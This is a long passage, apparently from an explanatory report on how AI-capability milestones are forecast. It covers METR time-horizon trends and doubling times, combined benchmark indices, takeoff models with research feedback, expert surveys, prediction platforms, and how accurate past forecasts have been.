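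A time horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long an AI can work alone. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an AI's chance of success on a particular task may be far from 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

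The human times also come from people who were new to the project. When outside contractors made some repairs to METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a newcomer a working month might therefore take an experienced colleague one to four days.

### From horizons to a doubling time

METR next plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line:

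> log₂ h = a + b × (release date)

The slope b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust the slope more than the horizon of any one model. If METR's tasks were unusually easy, every model's horizon would be too long, but the slope would be about the same.

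The slope depends on where the line starts. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates using 228 tasks. The doubling time was 196.5 days for the whole period since 2019, 130.8 days for models since 2023, and 88.6 days for models since 2024. Some of the apparent speed-up came from the change in tasks. The old task set had given a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper.

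These doubling times also predate 3 March 2026, when METR removed a statistical penalty that had made its success curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, but its effect on the slope should be small. About 6.5 doublings separate the first GPT-4 from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the January table. Cutting the last horizon by 20% removes a third of a doubling, which would lengthen the doubling time of 130.8 days by about 5%. Malo and colleagues refitted the line in October 2026 and got 129 days for the period since 2023, with an interval of 102 to 154.

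Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Both figures are third-hand, but the doubling time is close to the roughly four months that Malo and colleagues found.

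### From a doubling time to a date

If the doubling time stays the same, the date of a milestone is:

> date = start + doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present)

Kwa and colleagues use a target of 167 hours, which is about one month of full-time work. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, is a convenient starting point because METR's corrected estimate of its horizon is 12 hours, which is within the range METR trusts. The target is 13.9 times as long, so the horizon has to double 3.8 times to reach it (log₂ 13.9 = 3.8).

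The target is much further away at 80% success. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is only a little over an hour, according to METR's note. If we round that to one hour, the horizon must double 7.4 times to reach a working month. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons doubled about as fast as 50% horizons, so we can use the same doubling times for both rows of the table.

| Target | Doubling every 88.6 days (fit since 2024) | Every 130.8 days (since 2023) | Every 196.5 days (since 2019) |
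|---|---|---|---|
| Working month at 50% success | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| Working month at 80% success | November 2027 | September 2028 | January 2030 |

The second row also happens to give the dates for tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours) at 50% success. For Opus 4.6, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the date as much as requiring tasks twelve times as long.

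The choice of starting year affects the date more than the statistical uncertainty in any one trend line. The dates in the first row are 13 months apart, whereas the 102-to-154-day interval that Malo and colleagues give for their doubling time moves the date by only about six and a half months. An error in the starting horizon matters even less. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the tasks it has made public. At 130.8 days per doubling, that 40% cut delays the working-month milestone by about three months.

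The gap between the rows partly reflects how METR draws its curves. METR's curve-fitting method assumes that a strong model almost never fails very short tasks, so a few silly mistakes on those tasks make the whole curve shallower. When METR recalculated the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its results were now strictly better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. With those figures, requiring 80% success delays the date by about nine months instead of 15.

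Astra's reported horizon allows a rough check on the three doubling times. If growth continued from Opus 4.6, a model released in early September 2026 would have a horizon of about 62 hours with a doubling time of 88.6 days, 37 hours with 130.8 days, or 25 hours with 196.5 days. Astra's reported horizon of a working week, or 40 hours, is closest to the middle figure. This makes the January 2027 date look too early, though the evidence is weak because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Starting instead from Astra's 40 hours, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, gives April 2027. The 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues used the slower trend since 2019, and its central estimate for the same milestone was mid-2029.

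All these dates assume that each future doubling will take as long as past ones did. There is little reason to expect this when the quantity that doubles is human working time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used METR's data to estimate how hard each task is for AIs, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard. An AI could therefore need much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to a straight line, which is reassuring for recent trends. But METR's data stopped at 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks must continue the pattern.

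The dates also apply only to work like METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for the November update, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks inside OpenAI that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. It will probably take longer than the table suggests before AI can do a month of messy office work, and no one has a good estimate of how much longer.

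### Combining many benchmarks into one score

Measuring time horizons requires hundreds of tasks with human completion times, which most benchmarks lack. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary test scores instead. A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because models score almost nothing on it at first and almost 100% later. But many models have been tested on several benchmarks, and this overlap lets researchers put easy and hard tests on one scale, much as a teacher could compare two classes that sat different exams if some pupils had sat both.

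Each model gets a capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, which sets how quickly scores on it rise as models improve:

> score = σ( α × (C − D) )

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Ho and colleagues fitted capabilities and difficulties to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, so they gave WinoGrande, an old benchmark of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach with different numbering.

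The fitting procedure does not use release dates, yet the best models' capabilities lie near a straight line when plotted against time. The line rises by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended the line by three years and projected a capability of about 4.4 for October 2028.

A forecaster converts the projected capability into a score by putting it back into the formula. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 3.5 and a slope of 2, a model at GPT-5's level would score 15%, and a model at 4.4 would score 86%. The calculation also works in reverse, from a score to a date. A 50% score requires a capability of 3.5, which the frontier would reach in spring 2027 if it started at 2.65 in October 2025. A 90% score requires about 4.6, which the frontier would reach two years later.

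Capabilities can also be converted into time horizons. Ho and colleagues matched the two measures for models that had both and found:

> time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

At 0.55 units a year, this implies a doubling about every four months. For a capability of 4.4, the formula gives roughly 1,900 hours, close to a working year. Ho and colleagues report 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, and seem to be counting all 168 hours in a week. Rounding changes the figure a lot, since a capability of 4.4 gives 11 such weeks and 4.5 gives 17.

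The METR calculation also gives September 2028 for a working year, using the doubling time since 2023. Ho and colleagues built the conversion from METR's horizons, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two estimates were independent. It does show that the broader set of benchmarks has been rising at a compatible rate.

Forecasting with an index of this kind means assuming that one number can describe a model, and that future models will improve across different skills in roughly the same proportions as past ones. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than their index scores predicted on a coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and lower on GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text. If companies put more of their effort into coding, the index could keep rising as forecast while a skill outside its benchmarks barely improves.

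### Models that include the causes

A straight line on a logarithmic graph combines everything that drives AI progress. Some forecasters model the causes separately. These include the computing power, or compute, that companies can afford, and algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. The most contentious cause is the help AI gives to AI research.

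Older models of this kind focused on compute. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, for instance, estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, then projected when somebody could pay for it. As of early 2026, Sarma and colleagues put the central AGI estimates from compute-centred models in the 2030s. They also warn that the influential models have not been independently checked enough.

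The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, built a model that accounts for AI speeding up AI research. It simulates a leading AI company whose compute and staff grow. The company's research improves its algorithms, although each improvement is harder to find than the last. The model multiplies compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute", and uses METR's time-horizon trend to help estimate how much effective compute the company needs before AI can do all its coding. As AI takes over the coding, and later the choice of experiments, research speeds up and the next improvements arrive sooner. The group runs the model many times with different plausible inputs to get a range of dates.

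METR (2026) mentions a simplified version that one of its researchers published, which forecasts when AI will do nearly all AI research and development.

Choosing the inputs still takes a lot of judgment. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model, but their January 2026 medians for AGI are about four years apart. They choose some inputs differently, and both adjust the results for things they think the model leaves out.

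Feedback affects distant dates more than near ones. A simple way to see this is to suppose that each doubling of the time horizon takes a fixed fraction r of the time the previous one took. If the first doubling takes d days, then n doublings take:

> d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Suppose d is 130.8 days and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so r is 0.9. With Opus 4.6 again as the starting point, the working month arrives in April 2027 instead of June 2027, and the working year in January 2028 instead of September 2028. Because rⁿ shrinks towards zero, the total time for all the doublings can never exceed 10 × d, so the formula produces an infinite time horizon in September 2029.

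Kwa and colleagues note that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon, because there might be no task length at which its success rate dropped below 50%. But the projected date for reaching one is extremely sensitive to how much quicker each doubling is than the last, which is hard to measure. If each doubling is 5% quicker instead of 10%, the date moves to April 2033.

Forecasters got some evidence on the strength of this feedback in November 2026, after METR had spent nearly three months examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of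 the speed-up to the use of AI, but with much less confidence.

This was more than some close observers had expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Thezvi also says that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away.

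That extrapolation relies heavily on limited evidence. METR's figure is based on a capability index that covers easily checked tasks, and METR suspects that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Doubling the overall pace of progress a second time may also be hard. Suppose half of a company's progress used to come from growing compute and half from better algorithms. To double the total, AI has to make the algorithmic half three times as fast, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. To double it again, AI would have to make that half seven times as fast as it was originally.

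A forecaster who models the causes of progress can work out a new date when one of them changes, for example if a chip shortage halves the growth of compute or a government orders a pause. A trend line offers no way to do this. But the forecaster has to assume that the relationships between the causes stay the same, including how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much research depends on compute for experiments. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

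### Dating a milestone that has no benchmark

None of these methods can date the 3D milestone directly, because nobody has published a long, independent series of measurements for it. Meshy has scores for two successive versions on its own test of surface detail. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so it is impossible to tell from these scores whether the trend is real.

One workaround is to use METR's trend and correct for the difference between fields. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceive images poorly. If the same gap applies to 3D modelling, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would shrink to between 7 and 18 minutes. The Chinese studio in the previous section used to spend about five days, or 40 working hours,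 on some simple assets. A 40-hour horizon would be seven to eight and a half doublings away. At 130.8 days per doubling, AI would reach it between August 2028 and February 2029.

The calculation behind those dates fails at its first step, which assumes that the longer a 3D job takes a person, the harder it is for AI. Today's tools don't follow that pattern. Meshy managed separate strands of hair, which take an artist a long time, but struggled with two people's relative heights, which an artist could fix by dragging a slider. METR found that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no correlation with whether a model succeeded, even though price should roughly track the hours a job takes. Nguyen and Fithian cite other work that found human time a poor guide to AI success in understanding video.

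A combined index doesn't depend on how long tasks take people, but it would need a 3D benchmark with a known difficulty and slope. Estimating those requires scores from several models, including some that do fairly well. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks that almost every model still fails, which would make the forecast dates too late.

The causal models provide only a latest plausible date. An AI that can do most human mental work should be able to make a game prop, so anyone who accepts Kokotajlo's median of the end of 2030 for AGI should think it at least about 50% likely that the 3D milestone will be technically possible by then. It could become possible years earlier, but we can't tell how many from the AGI forecast.

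The better option is to start measuring. An organiser could run the test from the first section's draft question, with its 100 objects and pass mark of 80, every year. Suppose 20 objects passed at the end of 2026 and 35 at the end of 2027. The formula Ho and colleagues use implies that the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of objects that pass, rises in a straight line if capability does. Here it rises by 0.77 during 2027 and must rise another 2.0 to reach the value for 80%. At that rate, 80 objects would pass in about August 2030.

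Two rounds of testing still wouldn't give a reliable date, because with 100 objects, luck alone can easily shift a score by four or five points. If the true pass rates were 16% and 40%, the same calculation would give mid-2029, and if they were 24% and 30%, it would give 2035. METR could fit a useful line partly because it tested models released over a span of six years. A 3D benchmark could get a longer record sooner by also testing older systems that still run, such as OpenAI's Shap-E from 2023.

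## How do surveys, expert panels and prediction platforms arrive at dates?

A forecaster who has no benchmark can still ask people who know the field. The question can be about any milestone that fits in a sentence, such as an AI writing a bestselling novel, and respondents can consider factors that no chart records. But a single published year may summarise thousands of conflicting answers, and it depends heavily on how the organisers chose the people, worded the question and combined the replies.

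### How AI Impacts turns answers into a year

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents answered the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. It got 2,052 replies and discarded those from people it had invited by mistake.

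In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each respondent gets a few randomly chosen narrow tasks and one of two versions of the timing question. Some respondents see fixed years and give the probability that a task will be feasible within, say, 10, 20 and 50 years. Others see fixed probabilities and name the years by which they think the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both versions give three points on a curve of probability that rises over time.

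AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's points, using a gamma distribution, which can rise early and then flatten into a long tail. It then averages the curves:

> F(t) = ( F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t) ) / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that the task will be feasible by year t, and the published median is the year in which the average, F(t), reaches 50%. Suppose three people put the chance by 2042 at 90%, 55% and 5%. The average is 50%, so the published date is 2042, although one person is nearly sure the task will be feasible by then and another is nearly sure it won't.

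A gamma curve always climbs towards 100%, so it cannot represent the view that a milestone will never happen. Otherwise, the curve's exact shape matters little. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers using flexible curves that pass exactly through each person's points, and the combined dates changed only slightly.

### Six narrow milestones

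AI Impacts has kept most of its narrow tasks since 2016. The table gives the 2016 median dates for six of them.

| Task | 2016 median | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop employee | 2022 | Later than the median |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | Earlier: chatbots could do it by 2023 |
| Write a song that listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist | 2027 | Unsettled |
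| Turn a short video of a place into a 3D model good enough to film from a very different angle | 2028 | Earlier, for places the camera saw well |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2049 | No clear case yet |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Almost certainly earlier, by two decades or more |

The researchers were too optimistic about the robot and too pessimistic about essays and mathematics. The verdict on the Putnam forecast rests partly on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where an OpenAI model won a gold medal in 2025, as *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) mentions. The Olympiad is for school pupils and the Putnam covers university material, but models have improved considerably since 2025.

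The 3D scene milestone is the closest of the six to making assets by conversation. In 2020, eight years before the median date, the first NeRFs could already do much of the task from sets of photographs. They struggled with anything the camera hadn't seen, so a strict judge could still say they didn't meet the milestone. Judgments of the song milestone also vary, depending on how carefully the listeners listen and how well they know the artist.

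Some of these dates changed considerably in later surveys. The news site DailyAI quotes AI Impacts as saying that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for a bestselling novel moved about nine years earlier and the date for automating the job of AI researcher about 25 years earlier. The date for the song hardly changed, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which presents the 2023 results, gives it at least a 50% chance by 2028.

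The same paper gives at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, or download a language model and fine-tune it (train it further for a new purpose) without help. Both milestones now look likely to arrive before then. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of METR's 12-hour software tasks, though a payment site also has to be secure, and "from scratch" doesn't specify how secure.

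### Every task or every occupation?

AI Impacts also asks about the end point, in two ways. It asks some respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others, chosen at random from the same pool, when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier. In every survey it has been more than half a century later:

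| Survey | Respondents | Median for every task | Median for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, but thinks the definitions and wording contribute. The order of the questions is another plausible cause. People in the occupations group first had to estimate when particular jobs, such as surgeon, would be automated, and to think of a job that would be among the last. Anyone who has just thought about such a job will probably give a later date for the automation of all jobs.

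Sarma and colleagues offer another explanation, that automating all labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would account for a long delay, but AI Impacts tells both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. Respondents may have ignored the instruction.

The two groups disagree much less about early dates. In 2023, according to DailyAI, the combined answers gave a 10% chance of automating every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037. That is a gap of ten years, compared with 69 at the median. The surveys are therefore more useful for preparing for an unusually early arrival than for finding the central date.

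Adamczewski dealt with the contradiction by pooling both groups' 2023 answers with equal weight, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This is fair if neither wording is better. But 2073 is a compromise between two answers that can't both be right, and few respondents in either group would give that date themselves. Even when the definition stays the same, Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts the dates by 10 to 15 years.

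### Who replies, and who doesn't

The median for every task fell by 12 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The release of ChatGPT between the two is the obvious explanation, but the sample also changed. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the 2016 and 2022 surveys went to authors from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. The 2023 survey added four more venues.

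Researchers have to survey the same people twice to tell whether forecasts changed because people changed their minds or because different people responded. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that did this with 49 of the 2016 respondents. The survey's organisers reworded many questions, including the definition of human-level AI, so most of its dates can't be added to the AI Impacts series.

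About 15% of the people AI Impacts invited to its survey responded in 2023, and about 10% did in 2024. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have bothered to open the survey. AI Impacts checked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is some reassurance, but AI Impacts could only compare groups by what it knew about everyone it invited, and it doesn't know what dates the people who didn't respond would have given.

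AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. This gap probably makes the survey's dates later. When Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI capabilities than the company researchers. Field's team invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through recommendations and personal connections, so we can't tell from the interviews how common each view is. Company staff have a stake in the outcome, but they also have better information because they see unreleased models.

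### A panel that answers again

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly to avoid the problem of changing samples. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, including computer scientists and economists, and of the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests.

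In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver on which electricity is an 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Many people changed their answers by more than these averages did, and in both directions. Of all the participants the institute compared, 15% raised their answer by more than a point and 11% lowered it by as much.

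The experts' median of 2050 for AGI, quoted in the first section, is conditional on a majority of the panel agreeing this century that AGI exists. On the same condition, the superforecasters' median was 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Under the institute's demanding definition, an AI would not count as AGI if it beat 90th-percentile professionals in every office job except one, or if it beat them in every office job but cost six times as much as a human.

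But AI Impacts' "every task" standard is harder still, since it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet its respondents gave an earlier date, 2042, and they answered 16 months before the institute's panel did. The definitions therefore can't explain why the panel's date is later. One possible reason is that the institute's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists. Requiring a majority of panelists to agree could also add some years.

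Under a looser definition, some researchers think AGI already exists. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports a poll of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Of those polled, 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. In the same poll, 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Because these shares add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of the sample must have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or will arrive within five years.

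The institute's panel judges some of its own questions, which makes its numbers easy to misread. In 2025 the institute described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each one as the closest match. The average expert said 23% would choose the "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after a critic objected. An expected share of the panel can be very different from a probability. If every panelist is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, they are all certain that it won't get a majority.

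### Metaculus

On Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time. For questions about dates, each person draws a probability distribution. The site numbers each person's latest entry from oldest to newest and gives entry n a weight proportional to e^√n. It then averages the distributions using those weights and takes the median as the headline date.

The weighting heavily favours recent entries. On a question with 1,900 forecasters, the newest 87 entries, fewer than 5% of the total, carry about 64% of the weight. A few dozen people can therefore move the date within days of news, while the guesses of people who lost interest years ago hardly count. But forecasters can usually see the current median before they enter their own forecast, which tempts them to stay near it.

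People arguing about AI often cite two Metaculus questions. The "weakly general AI" question requires a single system to pass as human in a typed conversation, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance test, and explore the first level of the 1984 video game "Montezuma's Revenge" after limited practice. The "first general AI system" question adds a much harder conversation test, broad exams, programming problems, and a robot that can assemble a model car from its instructions.

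In 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was around 2027. Sarma and colleagues write that Metaculus forecasts had gone from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even for questions that include robotics, which puts the harder milestone at roughly 2030. In late July 2026, Metaculus' list of AGI questions gave August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general system. Both dates were a year or two later than before, while AI was improving quickly.

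Part of such a slip is automatic and happens even without bad news. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that something will happen by mid-2026. If it hasn't happened by then, the forecaster has to scale the remaining 80% up to 100%, which moves the median later, to what used to be the 60% point.

The tests themselves may explain more of it. Chatbots passed the mathematics requirement years ago, but no company has much reason to enter its model in an old-fashioned conversation contest or teach it "Montezuma's Revenge". The 2028 date therefore depends partly on whether forecasters expect anyone to run the tests. Better language models also do little to meet the model car requirement, which takes good robot hands.

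### When people disagree with the trend line

One question in the institute's spring 2026 survey can also be answered by extrapolating METR's trend, so comparing the answers shows how people's judgment changes the forecast. The survey asked when an AI would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. When it opened on 20 April, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, which had to double 2.4 times to reach eight hours. That takes until March 2027 if the horizon doubles every 130.8 days, or August 2027 on the slower trend since 2019. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

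All three groups expected slower progress than the trend, but their median forecasts for the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 were close, at 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. A new model had already reached that range before the survey closed. The public's forecasts imply one doubling in about eight months, then at least seven years for each later doubling. The experts' forecasts imply that each doubling after 2026 would take roughly two and a half to three and a quarter years.

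It's hard to think of a view of AI that would justify such a sudden slowdown. More likely, panelists anchored on the current figure when answering the question about 2026 and relied on a general feeling about AI when answering the other. These are medians of separate answers, so individual panelists may have been more consistent.

A careful forecaster would also have reason to give a later date than the trend implies, because METR would need time to build harder tasks before anyone could say the milestone had been reached. Extrapolating the horizons would not account for that delay. At the ratio between METR's 50% and 80% horizons in spring 2026, an 80% horizon of eight hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 45 hours, but METR's tasks could then reliably measure only up to 16 hours.

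People can also forecast things that trends in benchmark scores don't measure, such as adoption. Portfolio reports that the institute's experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%. Similarly, when a text-to-3D tool comes into routine use depends on prices, file formats and whether game artists will tolerate it, and someone who works in a studio may predict those better than any model would.

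Judgment can also respond to new evidence before it shows up in a trend, though people may then give too much weight to a single finding. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of his group, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it, would arrive before 2029. In November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought such an AI would probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors. AI Impacts, by contrast, took 21 months to publish survey answers from December 2024, when none of the models that later changed Kokotajlo's mind existed.

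## How accurate have dated forecasts been?

Most published dates for AI milestones are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. But since 2021, several contests and surveys have recorded forecasts for dates that have now passed.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

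> Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, the two possible scores are:

- the event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- it doesn't happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. On a set of questions about world events, superforecasters averaged 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

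Because the Brier score squares the error, and lower scores are better, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If someone believes an event is 70% likely and reports a probability of p, their expected score is 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p². This reaches its minimum of 0.21 when p is 0.7. Reporting 100% to sound decisive raises it to 0.30.

One way to score a forecast of a date is to split the question into "by the end of 2026?", "by the end of 2027?" and so on, score the probability for each year, and add up the results. A forecaster who misses by one year then gets a much smaller penalty than one who misses by ten.

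A single outcome can favour one forecaster over another. If one person gave an event a 2% chance and another gave it 8%, and it happens, the outcome was four times as likely under the second forecast. But one outcome can't show that a forecaster was wrong, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

Several forecasts also provide less evidence about accuracy when their outcomes share a cause. A 2025 survey by the website AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models in three areas: cyberattacks, autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports median forecasts of 60%, 65% and 30%. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. But all three outcomes depended on how good one company's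 models became and how that company chose to rate them, so they are closer to one test than three.

### Contests that underestimated progress

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Forecasters had to predict the best score any AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, and each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. They gave full probability distributions. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) compares the first year's central forecasts with the results:

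| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, from school to postgraduate level) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were both in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. The 50.3% on MATH came from Minerva, a model that appeared on the day the question closed. The best score until then had been about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the same forecasts would have looked too optimistic.

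The forecasts were off partly because Hypermind limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Eli Lifland, who took part, thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 for a forecast with no such limit. Samotsvety gave about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% in 2026, four years after a model actually scored 50.3%.

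A new benchmark is hard to forecast because it has almost no history. When the forecasters began, researchers had tried only a few models on MATH. One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that scores on an older language test, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Forecasters who had looked at such cases might have allowed for more surprises.

Forecasters did better the next year, when they had more information. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the results fell near the middle of his distributions, with MATH (69.6%) at the 41st percentile and MMLU at the 66th. Metaculus did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining two existing models' techniques would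 already give 74.2%.

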